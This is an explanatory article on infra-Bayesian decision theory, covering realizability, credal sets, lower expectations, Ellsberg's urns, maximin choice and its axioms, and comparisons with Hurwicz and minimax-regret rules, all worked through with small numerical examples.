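# Infra-Bayesian decision theory: choosing under uncertainty that no single probability distribution captures, and optimising an imperfect proxy safely

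## Why a single probability distribution may not be enough

Infra-Bayesian decision theory is a mathematical theory of belief, choice and learning for an agent whose hypotheses cannot describe its world exactly. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), has developed it since 2020 with Alexander Appel, who posts online as Diffractor. It modifies Bayesian decision theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. A Bayesian agent puts all its uncertainty into one probability distribution, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of distributions and judges each plan by its worst expected result across the set. This makes the mathematics harder and the agent more cautious. Kosoy justifies the change by arguing that the Bayesian guarantees depend on an assumption that an agent cannot expect to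 meet when it is part of the world it reasons about.

### The Bayesian account

Brittany Gelb's *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) introduces the standard theory with a bird and some levers. A version with two levers is enough to show all the parts. When the bird steps on a lever, the lever either releases seeds (worth 1) or does nothing (worth 0). Lever A releases seeds half the time, and the bird knows this. Lever B releases seeds either 90% or 20% of the time, and the bird cannot tell which.

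The *environment* is the mechanism behind the levers, formally a rule that takes the history and the latest action and returns a probability distribution over the next observation. The bird's *policy* is a rule that takes the history and returns the next action, possibly at random. The *prior* is the set of probabilities that the bird gives to the candidate environments before it has seen anything, say 0.4 for generous and 0.6 for stingy. The *expected utility* of an action is the average worth of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For lever B that is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48, slightly less than the 0.5 for lever A, so a bird with one turn should take A.

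With two turns, B becomes the better first choice, because the bird can learn from the result. *Bayes' rule* multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability it gave to what was observed, then rescales the results to sum to one. If B pays on the first turn, the products are 0.36 for "generous" and 0.12 for "stingy", which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25, and B's expected payoff on the second turn is 0.725. If B fails, the probability of "generous" drops to about 0.08 and the bird should switch to A. Trying B first and staying only if it pays has an expected total of 1.088, against 1 for pressing A twice. No other policy does better under this prior, so this one is *Bayes-optimal*.

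*Regret* is how much less a policy earns than a bird that already knew the environment would have earned. If B is stingy, the policy earns 0.64 on average and the informed bird earns 1, so the regret is 0.36. If B is generous, the regret is only 0.04. Much of learning theory studies how small an agent can keep its regret as the number of turns grows.

### Realizability

The example includes an unstated assumption that lever B is either generous or stingy. This is a case of *realizability*, the assumption that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. A prior has a *grain of truth* when it gives the true hypothesis any probability above zero.

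A very small grain will do. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof for an agent that only forecasts a sequence of bits. Write ξ for the agent's overall distribution, a weighted average of its hypotheses μᵢ with prior weights wᵢ. An average of this kind is at least as large as any one of its terms, so for every sequence x

ξ(x) ≥ wᵢ μᵢ(x), and therefore −log ξ(x) ≤ −log μᵢ(x) − log wᵢ.

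The quantity −log ξ(x) is the agent's total log loss, a penalty that grows as the agent gives less probability to what happens. The agent's loss can exceed that of the true hypothesis by at most −log wᵢ, no matter how long the sequence runs. If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 1/1024, the excess is at most ten bits in total. The agent's forecasts also converge to the true probabilities, by a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins known as merging of opinions. For an agent that also acts, this holds only for the policy it follows, and the agent may stay wrong forever about what other policies would have brought.

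Without a grain of truth, these guarantees no longer hold, and what happens then depends on the case. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, considers an agent that watches coin flips and assumes a fixed unknown bias, with all biases equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. If the flips strictly alternate, the forecast settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but does no great harm. If they instead come in runs of doubling length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on), the forecast never settles, because each run is longer than the whole history before it. After seven flips, for example, the agent gives heads a probability of 2/3, and the next eight flips are all tails.

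A misspecified prior sometimes works and sometimes fails badly, and an agent cannot use the Bayesian theorems to determine which case it is in. Some guarantees still hold if the environment is ergodic, meaning roughly that it settles into stable long-run statistics. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy rejected this assumption as too strong for realistic cases.

### Why the true world is missing from the prior

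Kosoy's main argument is that an agent's hypotheses cannot include an exact description of the world. The agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each must take less computation than the agent as a whole. But the world contains the agent, so an exact description of the world takes at least as much computation to run as the agent does. On AXRP she described Bayesian agents as holding a "dogmatic belief" that the world has low computational complexity. They give this false claim a probability of one because it is true in every hypothesis they consider.

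Other agents cause the same problem. Gelb's example is Omega, the standard predictor in decision-theory puzzles. If Omega can model Bob perfectly, Bob cannot model Omega equally well, because his model of Omega would have to include a perfect model of himself. A perfect self-model leads to a paradox, since Bob could look up the prediction of his next act and do the opposite.

A commenter under Gelb's post doubted that this has much to do with learning. Suppose a learner must decide which of two functions is labelling graphs. One gives the size of the largest clique (a group of points all linked to each other), and the other gives the size of the largest independent set (a group with no links at all). No efficient algorithm is known for either. But the learner can ask for the label of a graph of n points in which every pair is linked, which is n under the first function and 1 under the second.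 So hypotheses that take too much computation to simulate can still be easy to tell apart. The reply in the thread granted this but called such cases contrived, saying it seems extremely implausible that a class of hypotheses that people can write down and an agent can feasibly learn would also contain an exact description of the universe. Nobody in the exchange offered a proof, though a counterexample is hard to picture.

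### The anti-inductive sequence

The obvious Bayesian answer is to use a broader prior. Computer programs can be listed, so there are only countably many computable hypotheses, and an agent could in principle give each a positive weight. Sterkenburg confirms that the resulting mixture forecasts correctly in every computable environment. However, Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic proves that no computer can run this mixture.

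For any forecasting rule that a computer can run, there is a computable sequence on which the rule loses at least one bit of log loss at every step. A short program can produce this sequence by repeatedly running the rule on the bits so far and outputting a next bit to which the rule gives a probability of 1/2 or less. The rule's total loss therefore grows without limit. If the prior behind the rule had given the sequence any positive weight w, the total loss could never have exceeded −log w, so the prior must have given it zero weight.

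The anti-inductive sequence for a prior always takes the outcome to which the prior gives the lower probability, with ties going to heads. Laplace's rule initially gives heads and tails equal probability, so the first outcome is heads. Heads then becomes more probable under the rule, so the second outcome is tails, which makes the probabilities equal again. The sequence therefore alternates between heads and tails. Adding this alternating sequence to the prior as a new hypothesis with a weight of one half doesn't solve the problem. The new prior gives heads a probability of 3/4 on the first flip, so its own anti-inductive sequence starts with tails, which rules out the added hypothesis after one observation. Any computable prior, however broad, still excludes a world that contains the prior and always produces the outcome the prior makes less likely.

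Ray Solomonoff's 1964 proposal, the most famous broad prior, was an attempt to avoid this problem by loosening what counts as computable. It mixes hypotheses whose probabilities a program can approach from below without ever establishing how close it has come. This wider class contains its own mixture, but forecasts are ratios of such probabilities, and a program cannot in general approach a ratio from below. Sterkenburg uses this gap to show that the diagonal argument applies again one level up. The resulting forecaster's successive guesses eventually settle down, with no signal of when. To act, an agent has to stop and use its current guess, and if a program determines when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable forecaster with its own anti-inductive sequence. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) identifies a related tension between two standard defences of the method.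 Supporters answer the charge of arbitrariness by saying that different Solomonoff priors converge with enough data, and the charge of uncomputability by saying that computable approximations exist, but these approximations do not always converge.

The anti-inductive sequence becomes a realistic worry when something in the environment can compute the agent's forecasts and gains from its errors, which is not true of coins or planets. Gelb describes a bet of this kind. Omega asks Bob, a Bayesian, one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. Bob may bet yes, bet no or decline; a correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Under any single distribution, one of the two answers has a probability of at least 1/2, so Bob expects to gain at least five cents by betting, and he bets. But Omega is good at predicting both the answers and Bob, and it asks a question that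 Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average, when he could have declined and lost nothing.

Gelb notes that Bob could learn to decline if his prior included the hypothesis that his own bet influences the right answer. But he would then hold a false belief about what causes what.

### Bayesians who model each other

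The strongest Bayesian reply comes from game theory. In 1993 Kalai and Lehrer posed the *grain-of-truth problem*, which is to find a reasonably large class of strategies that includes the best strategies of Bayesian players whose priors range over that class. This is hard because the best response to a whole class tends to be more complex than anything in it, and for two decades most of the results were impossibility theorems. Leike and colleagues offered the first general answer in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Their agents share a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device, and keeps its answers consistent. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues concede that the 2016 version did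 not correctly solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and claim to solve it. Their class contains every computable strategy along with the Bayes-optimal ones, and they prove that suitable learners in it converge towards equilibrium even in games whose rules they do not know.

So Bayesian agents of equal power can, in principle, hold true beliefs about one another. However, their strategies are only limit-computable, meaning that a program can compute them only through guesses that settle at some unknown time. Wyeth and colleagues stress that programs can approximate the construction as closely as one likes. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) acknowledge this progress but still consider the search for a general and natural class open. The two views can be reconciled, since the oracle result suggests that the obstacle is computation rather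 than Bayes' rule itself, and agents running on real hardware have no oracle.

### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and where the theory came from

Learning theory already had an approach that does not require realizability, called agnostic learning. It assumes nothing about the environment and guarantees only that the learner will do about as well as the best strategy in some fixed list. Kosoy and Pathak review how poorly this works in reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions affect what it observes and the rewards it receives. Agnostic learning usually needs an impractical amount of data in this setting, and only very simple problems have good bounds.

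Kosoy's intermediate approach rests on a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921 between *risk*, where the probabilities are given, and what people now call *Knightian uncertainty*, where the agent has none to assign. For example, suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are either all yellow or all black. Drawing a red ball is a risk, with a probability of one in three. Whether the urn contains any yellow balls is Knightian uncertainty if the agent has no further information. A Bayesian turns Knightian uncertainty into risk by choosing a probability.

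*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy 2017) lets an agent leave some probabilities unspecified. Suppose that in a stream of bits every second bit copies the one before it, and that the bits being copied follow no pattern the agent could compute. An *incomplete model* can state the copying rule and leave the rest open. Formally, it is a convex set of distributions, in this case all those in which the rule holds. When Filan asked on AXRP why a Bayesian could not average over the set, Kosoy answered that the average is itself a single distribution, with definite forecasts for the bits about which the agent knows nothing. The paper proves that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge to every model on the list that the world satisfies, even if an adversary who sees the forecasts chooses everything those models leave open. The world must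 still satisfy a model on the list, but that model only has to get one property of the world right, whereas a Bayesian needs a hypothesis that gets the whole world right.

The 2017 paper dealt only with prediction. In 2020 Kosoy and Appel published a sequence of posts that extended the idea to agents that act, and named it infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy credits *imprecise probability*, an existing field that studies sets of distributions, though she had read little of it when she had the idea. She sees the link to reinforcement learning as the main novelty. The posts are notoriously difficult to read. Kosoy and Appel now say that the notation is obsolete, and send newcomers to Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a five-part introduction begun in 2025.

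### Uncertainty about what is valuable

The bird was certain that it wanted seeds, but often an agent can only see a *proxy*, a utility function that stands in for the true one. Suppose the bird can hear each feeder click but has to choose a lever before it sees any seeds. On ordinary levers clicks and seeds go together, so counting clicks works well. But if the bird picks the lever that clicks most out of a thousand, it may well end up with a jammed feeder that clicks all day and releases nothing. This is *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimises the measure. A wider search can make the outcome worse, because it turns up more levers whose clicks don't correspond to seeds.

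The bird could know the exact click rate of every lever and still not know which one is worth pressing, because its uncertainty about the clicks concerns what is valuable. Kosoy and Appel built their theory for uncertainty about how the world works, such as the bird's earlier uncertainty about lever B. When the uncertainty is about what is valuable, the counterpart of a set of distributions is a set of utility functions, any of which might be the true one.

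## Stating what is known and what is not

### Credal sets and lower expectations

Infra-Bayesian agents represent all their beliefs with sets of probability distributions, as Kosoy's incomplete models did for streams of bits. The basic object is a *credal set*, a set of distributions that is non-empty, closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (if it contains two distributions, it also contains every weighted average of them).

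The term comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who defended sets of probabilities as a model of rational belief from 1974 onwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, Levi argued that someone who declines to name a probability need not be confused about their own opinion, and may have reached "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence doesn't support any particular number. Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* built a full theory of statistics on such sets and gave the field its usual name.

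To use a credal set, the agent needs a way to value a bet. Let f be a payoff that is worth f(ω) if the outcome is ω. Under a single distribution p its expected value is E_p[f] = Σ p(ω) f(ω). A credal set C yields one such number for each of its members, and the *lower expectation* is the smallest of them:

L_C(f) = min over p in C of E_p[f].

The largest expected value of f over C is the upper expectation, which equals −L_C(−f). If C has only one member, the lower and upper expectations are equal and the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member has a precise opinion about everything. The lower expectation is then the opinion of the member who is most pessimistic about a given bet, and this may be a different member for different bets.

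### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg made urns the standard test case in 1961. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls, and the agent knows only that the share q of red balls lies between 0.3 and 0.6. The agent's credal set contains one distribution for each q in that interval. A bet that pays 1 if the ball is red has expected value q, so its lower expectation is 0.3. The same bet on black has expected value 1 − q, which is smallest when q = 0.6, so its lower expectation is 0.4. One of the colours is certain to come up, but the two lower expectations add up to only 0.7, which is less than 1 by the width of the interval, 0.3.

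Kosoy (2024) points out in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that the values a Bayesian with a single distribution gives the red bet and the black bet always add up to the full prize. Yet people offered a $100 prize usually value each bet less when they don't know the mix of colours than when the urn is half red and half black. If their credal set for the probability of red runs from ½ − t to ½ + t, each bet is worth 100(½ − t) dollars, which is less than $50.

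Ellsberg also described an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the opposite, so no single distribution fits both. The lower expectations fit both, since they are 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue".

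How much this proves about people is open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which the pattern was rarer than its fame suggests. It also describes Al-Najjar and Weinstein's rival explanation that people suspect whoever offers the bet has some advantage over them. A Bayesian with that suspicion could choose the same way. The infra-Bayesian case for credal sets rests on the limits on what an agent can model, so it doesn't depend on settling this dispute. The urn is mainly a small example where all the numbers are visible.

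The agent can also let a fair coin choose the colour. The expected value is then ½q + ½(1 − q) = 0.5, whatever q is. So the lower expectation is 0.5, which is higher than for either colour alone, and no other weighting of the colours does better. Randomising is a hedge here because a composition of the urn that is bad for one bet is good for the other. A Bayesian never gains by randomising here, since at least one of the two pure bets always has an expected value at least as high as the coin's.

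The hedge works only if the urn's contents do not depend on how the coin lands. If somebody could see the result and then choose the worst permitted q, the agent would get 0.3 half the time and 0.4 the other half, or 0.35 on average.

Requiring a credal set to be convex can seem unjustified. Suppose the agent learns that an urn is either one quarter red or three quarters red. Convexity adds every average of these two opinions, including one that gives red a probability of one half. Levi argued that an agent torn between two opinions should keep every potential compromise open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his reasons for favouring averages unclear, and adds that an average can break an independence on which both opinions agree. For example, if the agent draws twice and replaces the ball in between, the draws are independent under either opinion, and the chance of two reds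 is 1/16 or 9/16. The even average gives each draw a one-half chance of red but makes the chance of two reds 5/16, rather than the 1/4 that independence would require.

Kosoy has a simpler reason for convexity. The expected value of a bet under an average of two distributions lies between its expected values under the two, so adding the average never lowers the minimum. The same holds for adding the boundary. An agent that looks only at lower expectations therefore behaves the same with or without the extra members. The worry about independence is still valid for people who read a credal set as a literal list of possibilities.

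### The same belief as a function on payoffs

An agent could throw away the set and keep only the lower expectations, one for every possible payoff. Mathematicians call a rule of this kind, which takes a whole payoff function and returns a number, a *functional*. For the first urn, with a payoff of a on red and b on black, it is

L(a, b) = min(0.3a + 0.7b, 0.6a + 0.4b).

Only the two ends of the interval appear, because an expected value that changes linearly with q is always smallest at one end.

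This functional is *concave*, which means that a blend of two payoffs is worth at least the average of their separate values, weighted in the same proportions. An equal blend of the red and black bets has a sure payoff of 0.5, while their separate values, 0.3 and 0.4, average 0.35. The gain from tossing the coin is an example of this concavity. For a single distribution the functional is linear, so a blend is worth exactly the weighted average.

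The agent loses no information by keeping the functional, because it can rebuild the set. A value of 0.3 for the red bet rules out every distribution with q below 0.3. A value of 0.4 for the black bet rules out every q above 0.6. What remains is the original interval. In general,

C = {p : E_p[f] ≥ L(f) for every payoff f}.

The graph of L is a curved surface over the space of payoffs. Each distribution is linear, so its graph is a flat sheet. L is the lower edge of the sheets in the credal set, which all lie on or above it. We can therefore find L from these sheets, and we can use L to find every flat sheet that never dips below it. This two-way relationship is an instance of *Legendre–Fenchel duality*.

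A functional that comes from a credal set is also monotone, meaning that if one payoff is at least as good as another in every outcome, its value is at least as high. Adding a constant to a payoff adds the same constant to its value, and doubling a payoff doubles its value. In 2020 Kosoy and Appel dropped these last two properties. For payoffs between 0 and 1, they required only that the functional be concave, monotone and suitably continuous, and that it assign 0 to a sure payoff of 0 and 1 to a sure payoff of 1. They proved that every such functional corresponds to exactly one *infradistribution*, the infra-Bayesian counterpart of a probability distribution.

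An infradistribution is again a set, but its members are *a-measures*. An a-measure pairs a measure, whose total weight need not be 1, with a constant that the agent needs for updating. Infradistributions that are equivalent to credal sets are called *crisp*, and ordinary probability distributions are the special case in which the functional is linear. The duality between sets and functionals is useful because some operations are obvious in one form and awkward in the other. It also underlies infrafunctions, which apply the same mathematics to uncertainty about values.

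### Hypotheses for an agent that acts

No action affects which ball is drawn from an urn. When an agent's actions can affect the outcome, a *partial hypothesis* maps each action to a credal set, or more generally an infradistribution, over what may happen next. In a longer interaction, it maps each policy to a set of distributions over complete histories.

"Every other bit is 0" is the simplest kind of partial hypothesis because it returns the same set for every policy. The set contains all distributions over infinite bit sequences in which the bits at even positions are 0. Suppose the agent may bet 1 at even odds on each bit, or decline. At an even position, a bet on 0 is certain to win 1. At an odd position, a bet on either value has a lower expectation of −1, so declining is better. The agent therefore profits from the even bits without needing a theory of the odd ones.

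Kosoy describes a less artificial case, a simplified city in which a planner sets the traffic lights. Two roads lead out of a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. If a light is red for r seconds and green for g, a driver meets a red light with probability r/(r + g) and then waits r/2 on average, so the expected wait is r²/(2(r + g)). The partial hypothesis fixes the expected traffic on the third road and the expected total number of leisure trips. It leaves open how residents divide those trips between the beach and the cinema, because that may depend on the weather, the films showing, or the lights themselves.

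For any setting of the lights, the worst distribution in the credal set sends all the leisure traffic down whichever road has the longer wait. A planner who goes by lower expectation therefore gains nothing by shortening the wait on the other road. The set is the same for every setting, and only its worst member changes. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor chooses doses for a patient with three symptoms, and the credal set changes with the doses. The dose determines how likely the first symptom is, up to a constant that varies between patients, while the second symptom is unpredictable at any dose.

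Kosoy and Appel moved from defining a partial hypothesis as a set of environments to defining it as a map from policies to credal sets, because different sets of environments can be impossible to tell apart. For example, a bird with two levers might consider two environments, one in which both levers release seeds and one in which neither does. Suppose a third is added, in which only lever A releases seeds. If the bird presses A, it sees what it would have seen in the first environment, and if it presses B, what it would have seen in the second. If it tosses a coin to choose, its chance of seeds is an average of the chances in the first two environments, which the credal set already includes because it is convex. The third environment therefore doesn't change the credal set for any policy. The map leaves out such distinctions and keeps everything that can affect a choice.

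### Two ways to combine hypotheses

An agent usually has several partial hypotheses and can combine them in two ways. Suppose one of its hypotheses is that q lies between 0.3 and 0.6, and another is that q is exactly 0.7.

If the agent gives each hypothesis a probability of one half, it forms a *probabilistic mixture*, whose lower expectation is the weighted average of the two lower expectations. For red this is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.5. The corresponding set contains every average of one member from each credal set, so red's probability is between 0.5 and 0.65. If the agent gives the hypotheses no weights, it forms a *Knightian union*, which contains both credal sets and every weighted average of their members. Then q may lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and the lower expectation of a bet is the smaller of its two original lower expectations, which for red is 0.3.

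| Bet | q from 0.3 to 0.6 | q = 0.7 | Mixture | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Black | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.3 |
| A fair coin picks the colour | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the mixture, betting on red is as good as tossing the coin. Under the union the coin is clearly better.

Which combination is right depends on whether the agent has a basis for the weights. If the urn on the table was chosen from two by a lottery with known odds, the mixture is correct, and the union would discard those odds. If the agent knows only that one of the two descriptions holds, the union is correct, because the agent would have no basis for a weight of one half.

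In Kosoy's standard set-up, the agent has a prior over partial hypotheses, so it treats uncertainty about which one is true as risk and keeps Knightian uncertainty within each one. A reader of Gelb's introduction asked what could justify the prior's probabilities when the truth lies outside every exact hypothesis the agent has. Kosoy replied that the agent's hypothesis class probably still contains some coarse but correct description of the truth. One can imagine starting from a prior that favours simple hypotheses but takes too much computation to use, then replacing each hypothesis with a coarser one that the agent can handle and keeping its weight. This suggests where a prior could come from but does not derive one. Kosoy also allows for Knightian uncertainty both between hypotheses and within them.

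The choice between a mixture and a union matters most when one hypothesis makes every action equally bad in the worst case. Suppose the agent gives 95% to an ordinary description of its situation and 5% to the hypothesis that anything may happen, including a meteor that kills everyone. Under the second hypothesis, every action has a lower expectation of 0. In the mixture, each action is worth 0.95 times its ordinary value, so the ranking of actions doesn't change. In the union, every action is worth 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another.

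### How wide to draw the set

The same problem can arise inside a single hypothesis. One reader of the 2020 posts suggested the rule that the environment must always be a legal chess position. The rule is true of a chess game, but it allows the agent to end up in checkmate whatever move it makes. The set is so wide that every move looks equally bad, and the hypothesis can't help the agent choose.

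The lower expectation is a guarantee only if the set contains the truth. If the set is too narrow, the agent can accept bets that lose on average. Suppose the urn really has q = 0.65, but the agent's set stops at 0.6. The agent values the black bet at 0.4 and will buy it for 0.38. The bet's true expected value is 0.35, so the agent loses 0.03 per bet on average.

The width of a credal set depends on more than the range of probabilities it allows for each event. Suppose a coin favours one side with probability 0.7, and the agent doesn't know which side. If the favoured side never changes, an agent that guesses whichever side has come up more often will eventually be right about 70% of the time, even in the worst case. If the favoured side may change at every flip, no method can guarantee more than 50%. The range of probabilities for any single flip is the same in both cases, but a credal set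 over whole sequences can also encode the assumption that the bias persists, which raises the guaranteed accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

### Does anything in reality fix the set?

In a discussion of the 2020 posts, a reader asked whether some aspect of reality ought to determine the agent's set. The worry comes from the duality, under which any cautious way of valuing bets that meets the conditions on the functional corresponds to some set. One can therefore always construct a "belief" that would justify such an agent's behaviour, and a belief constructed that way doesn't seem to be about the world.

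For crisp beliefs, Kosoy's answer was that the set is a claim that the true distribution lies inside it. If the claim is true, the agent's expected payoff is at least the lower expectation, but the theory gives no guarantee if it is false. A credal set is therefore true or false, but many sets can be true at once, since any set that contains a true set is also true. The smallest true set contains only the true distribution, and by the realizability argument an agent generally can't have that set. Which true set an agent should use then depends on what it can compute and learn.

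Non-crisp beliefs are harder to read as claims, because a distribution isn't simply inside or outside them. Kosoy suggests that they give a lower bound that varies with the true distribution. In her betting example, there are two outcomes, 0 and 1, and the agent values a payoff f at the smaller of 3f(0) and f(1). It has half a dollar and may bet any part of it at even odds. If it bets x on outcome 1, it ends with ½ − x or ½ + x, which it values at the smaller of 3(½ − x) and ½ + x. The best choice is x = ¼, with a value of ¾. An agent with a crisp belief would never need to bet only part of its money, because its value for a bet changes in proportion to the stake, so betting everything or nothing is always optimal.

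The true expected payoff can be lower than the agent's value of ¾. Suppose outcome 0 has probability p. The payoffs are ¼ and ¾, so the true expected payoff is ¾ − ½p, which equals the agent's value multiplied by 1 − ⅔p. For every other bet, the true expected payoff is at least the agent's value multiplied by the same factor. The factor is 1 if outcome 1 is certain and ⅓ if outcome 0 is certain. One can therefore treat the factor as a degree of membership and the belief as a fuzzy set of distributions, to which some belong more fully than others. Kosoy formally defines this reading only for certain classes of infradistribution, including the one in this example, where doubling a payoff doubles its value.

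## Choosing by worst-case expected value

A partial hypothesis tells the agent what could follow from each policy, and the agent then needs a rule for ranking the policies. Infra-Bayesian agents use the *maximin rule*. Let C(π) be the credal set for policy π, and let U be the agent's utility over complete histories. The value of the policy is

V(π) = min over p in C(π) of E_p[U],

and the agent picks a policy with the highest V(π). If it has a prior over several partial hypotheses, V(π) is the weighted average of their separate worst-case values, as in any probabilistic mixture.

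A maximin agent judges each action by its worst expected value, not its worst outcome. Suppose the agent can either take a free bet that pays 1 if a ball drawn from the urn is red and 0 otherwise, or accept a sure payoff of 0.1. The urn's share of red balls is between 0.3 and 0.6. The worst outcome of the bet is 0, so an agent that avoided the worst outcome would take the 0.1. The worst expected value of the bet is 0.3, so a maximin agent bets. Appel minimises over expected values because an agent that cared only about worst outcomes would put all its effort into avoiding them and neglect everything else. The two rules coincide only if the credal set is wide enough to include certainty of the worst outcome.

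Writers on the theory often call the minimisation "Murphy". *A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism* describes Murphy as a malevolent deity who controls the environment. Appel has warned readers not to take this literally, because Murphy is only a name for the "min" in the formula. The agent doesn't have to believe that anything is working against it, and if nothing is, it will usually get more than V(π).

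### The axioms behind the rule

Economists had studied this rule long before 2020. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) identified the preferences that amount to following it. Their agent ranks *acts*, which assign a lottery over outcomes to each state of the world. Four of their six axioms are standard in expected-utility theory. First, the agent can compare any two acts, and its comparisons are transitive. Second, small enough changes in probability don't overturn a strict preference. Third, an act that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. Fourth, the agent strictly prefers some act to another.

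The other two axioms, certainty independence and uncertainty aversion, replace the usual *independence axiom*. Under that axiom, an agent that prefers f to g must also prefer a lottery between f and any third act h to the same lottery between g and h. A maximin agent violates this in the urn example. It prefers a sure 0.35 to the red bet, which it values at 0.3. But if each is mixed half and half with the black bet, the red bet becomes a sure 0.5, while the sure 0.35 becomes an act worth ½ × 0.35 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.375. The preference reverses because the black bet hedges the uncertainty in the red bet, whereas the sure payoff has no uncertainty to hedge.

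*Certainty independence* keeps the requirement only when h is constant, that is, when h gives the same lottery in every state. If the agent mixes each option half and half with a sure payoff of 1, the mixtures are worth 0.675 and 0.65, so the order is unchanged. Gilboa and Schmeidler argue that people can picture mixtures with a constant more easily than mixtures with an arbitrary act, and that the full axiom doesn't account for hedging. Under the weaker axiom, the agent can no longer value its bets one at a time. The red bet alone is worth 0.3 to it. But if it already owns the black bet, worth 0.4, adding the red bet gives it a sure payoff of 1, so the red bet is then worth 0.6.

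*Uncertainty aversion* requires that if an agent is indifferent between f and g, it likes any lottery between them at least as much as either. An expected-utility maximiser satisfies this because it is indifferent between the lottery and the two acts. A maximin agent may strictly prefer the lottery. The axiom rules out agents that prefer uncertainty, such as one that values each act by its best case. If an urn is between 40% and 60% red, that agent would value a bet on either colour at 0.6, but a coin toss between the two bets at only 0.5.

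Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when they follow the maximin rule for some utility function and some closed convex set of distributions, and that the preferences determine this set uniquely. The theorem covers only crisp beliefs. Kosoy's bettor, who values a payoff f at the smaller of 3f(0) and f(1), violates certainty independence. The bettor prefers a sure 0.35 to an act that pays 0.1 on outcome 0 and 1 on outcome 1, which the bettor values at 0.3. Mixing each option evenly with a sure payoff of 1 reverses the preference, because the bettor then values the first at 0.675 and the second at 1.

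The theorem describes maximin agents but does not show that anyone ought to be one. Someone who finds the full independence axiom compelling can read the theorem as a precise account of what is wrong with maximin agents.

### Three rival rules

Suppose a farmer has to plant one of three crops in a region whose climate is either wet or dry, and has no basis for assigning a probability to either. The table shows the expected value of each crop's harvest in each climate. The farmer's credal set also contains every weighted average of the two climates, but each crop's smallest value, largest value and largest regret all occur when the climate is definitely wet or definitely dry.

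| Crop | Wet | Dry | Worst | Best | Hurwicz score (α = 0.6) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassava | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Maize | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.3 |
| Rice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Maximin selects cassava, and best-case choice selects rice. Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, writes it as α times the worst expected value plus 1 − α times the best. This rule selects maize at α = 0.6, cassava when α is above 0.75, and rice when α is below 0.5, so the farmer first has to decide how pessimistic to be. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), Hurwicz was less interested in this formula than in the class of rules that depend only on the best and worst cases.

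*A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) explains that all the rules in that class conflict with dominance, the principle that an option which is never worse than another and sometimes better should rank strictly higher. Maximin has the same problem. If a new kind of cassava yielded 0.6 in a wet climate and 0.4 in a dry one, maximin would rank it level with the old kind. Hurwicz's rule would rank the new kind higher, but if there were a third climate in between, it would not rank an option higher for a better yield there that left the best and worst cases unchanged. A prior over partial hypotheses helps, because the new cassava ranks higher if the farmer gives any weight to a second hypothesis that the climate is wet.

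*Minimax regret*, which Leonard Savage suggested, selects the crop whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how far a crop's yield falls short of the best crop's in the actual climate. Cassava falls 0.6 short of rice in a wet climate, while maize is never more than 0.3 short of the best crop, so the rule selects maize. Oddly, a crop nobody plants can change the choice. Sorghum, for example, yields 0 in a wet climate and 1 in a dry one. Making it available raises maize's largest regret to 0.7 and leaves cassava's at 0.6, so a farmer who has to plant a single crop switches from maize to cassava.

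Choosing by regret works better than maximin when there are data to learn from. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, study a planner choosing a treatment when the data cannot fully determine its effect. They prove that, in a large class of such problems, a planner can maximise worst-case welfare by ignoring all the data. For example, suppose standard care has a known value and a new treatment may be better or worse. If the new treatment is worse, any rule that sometimes prescribes it does worse on average than standard care. Never prescribing it, whatever the trial data show, therefore gives the best worst case.

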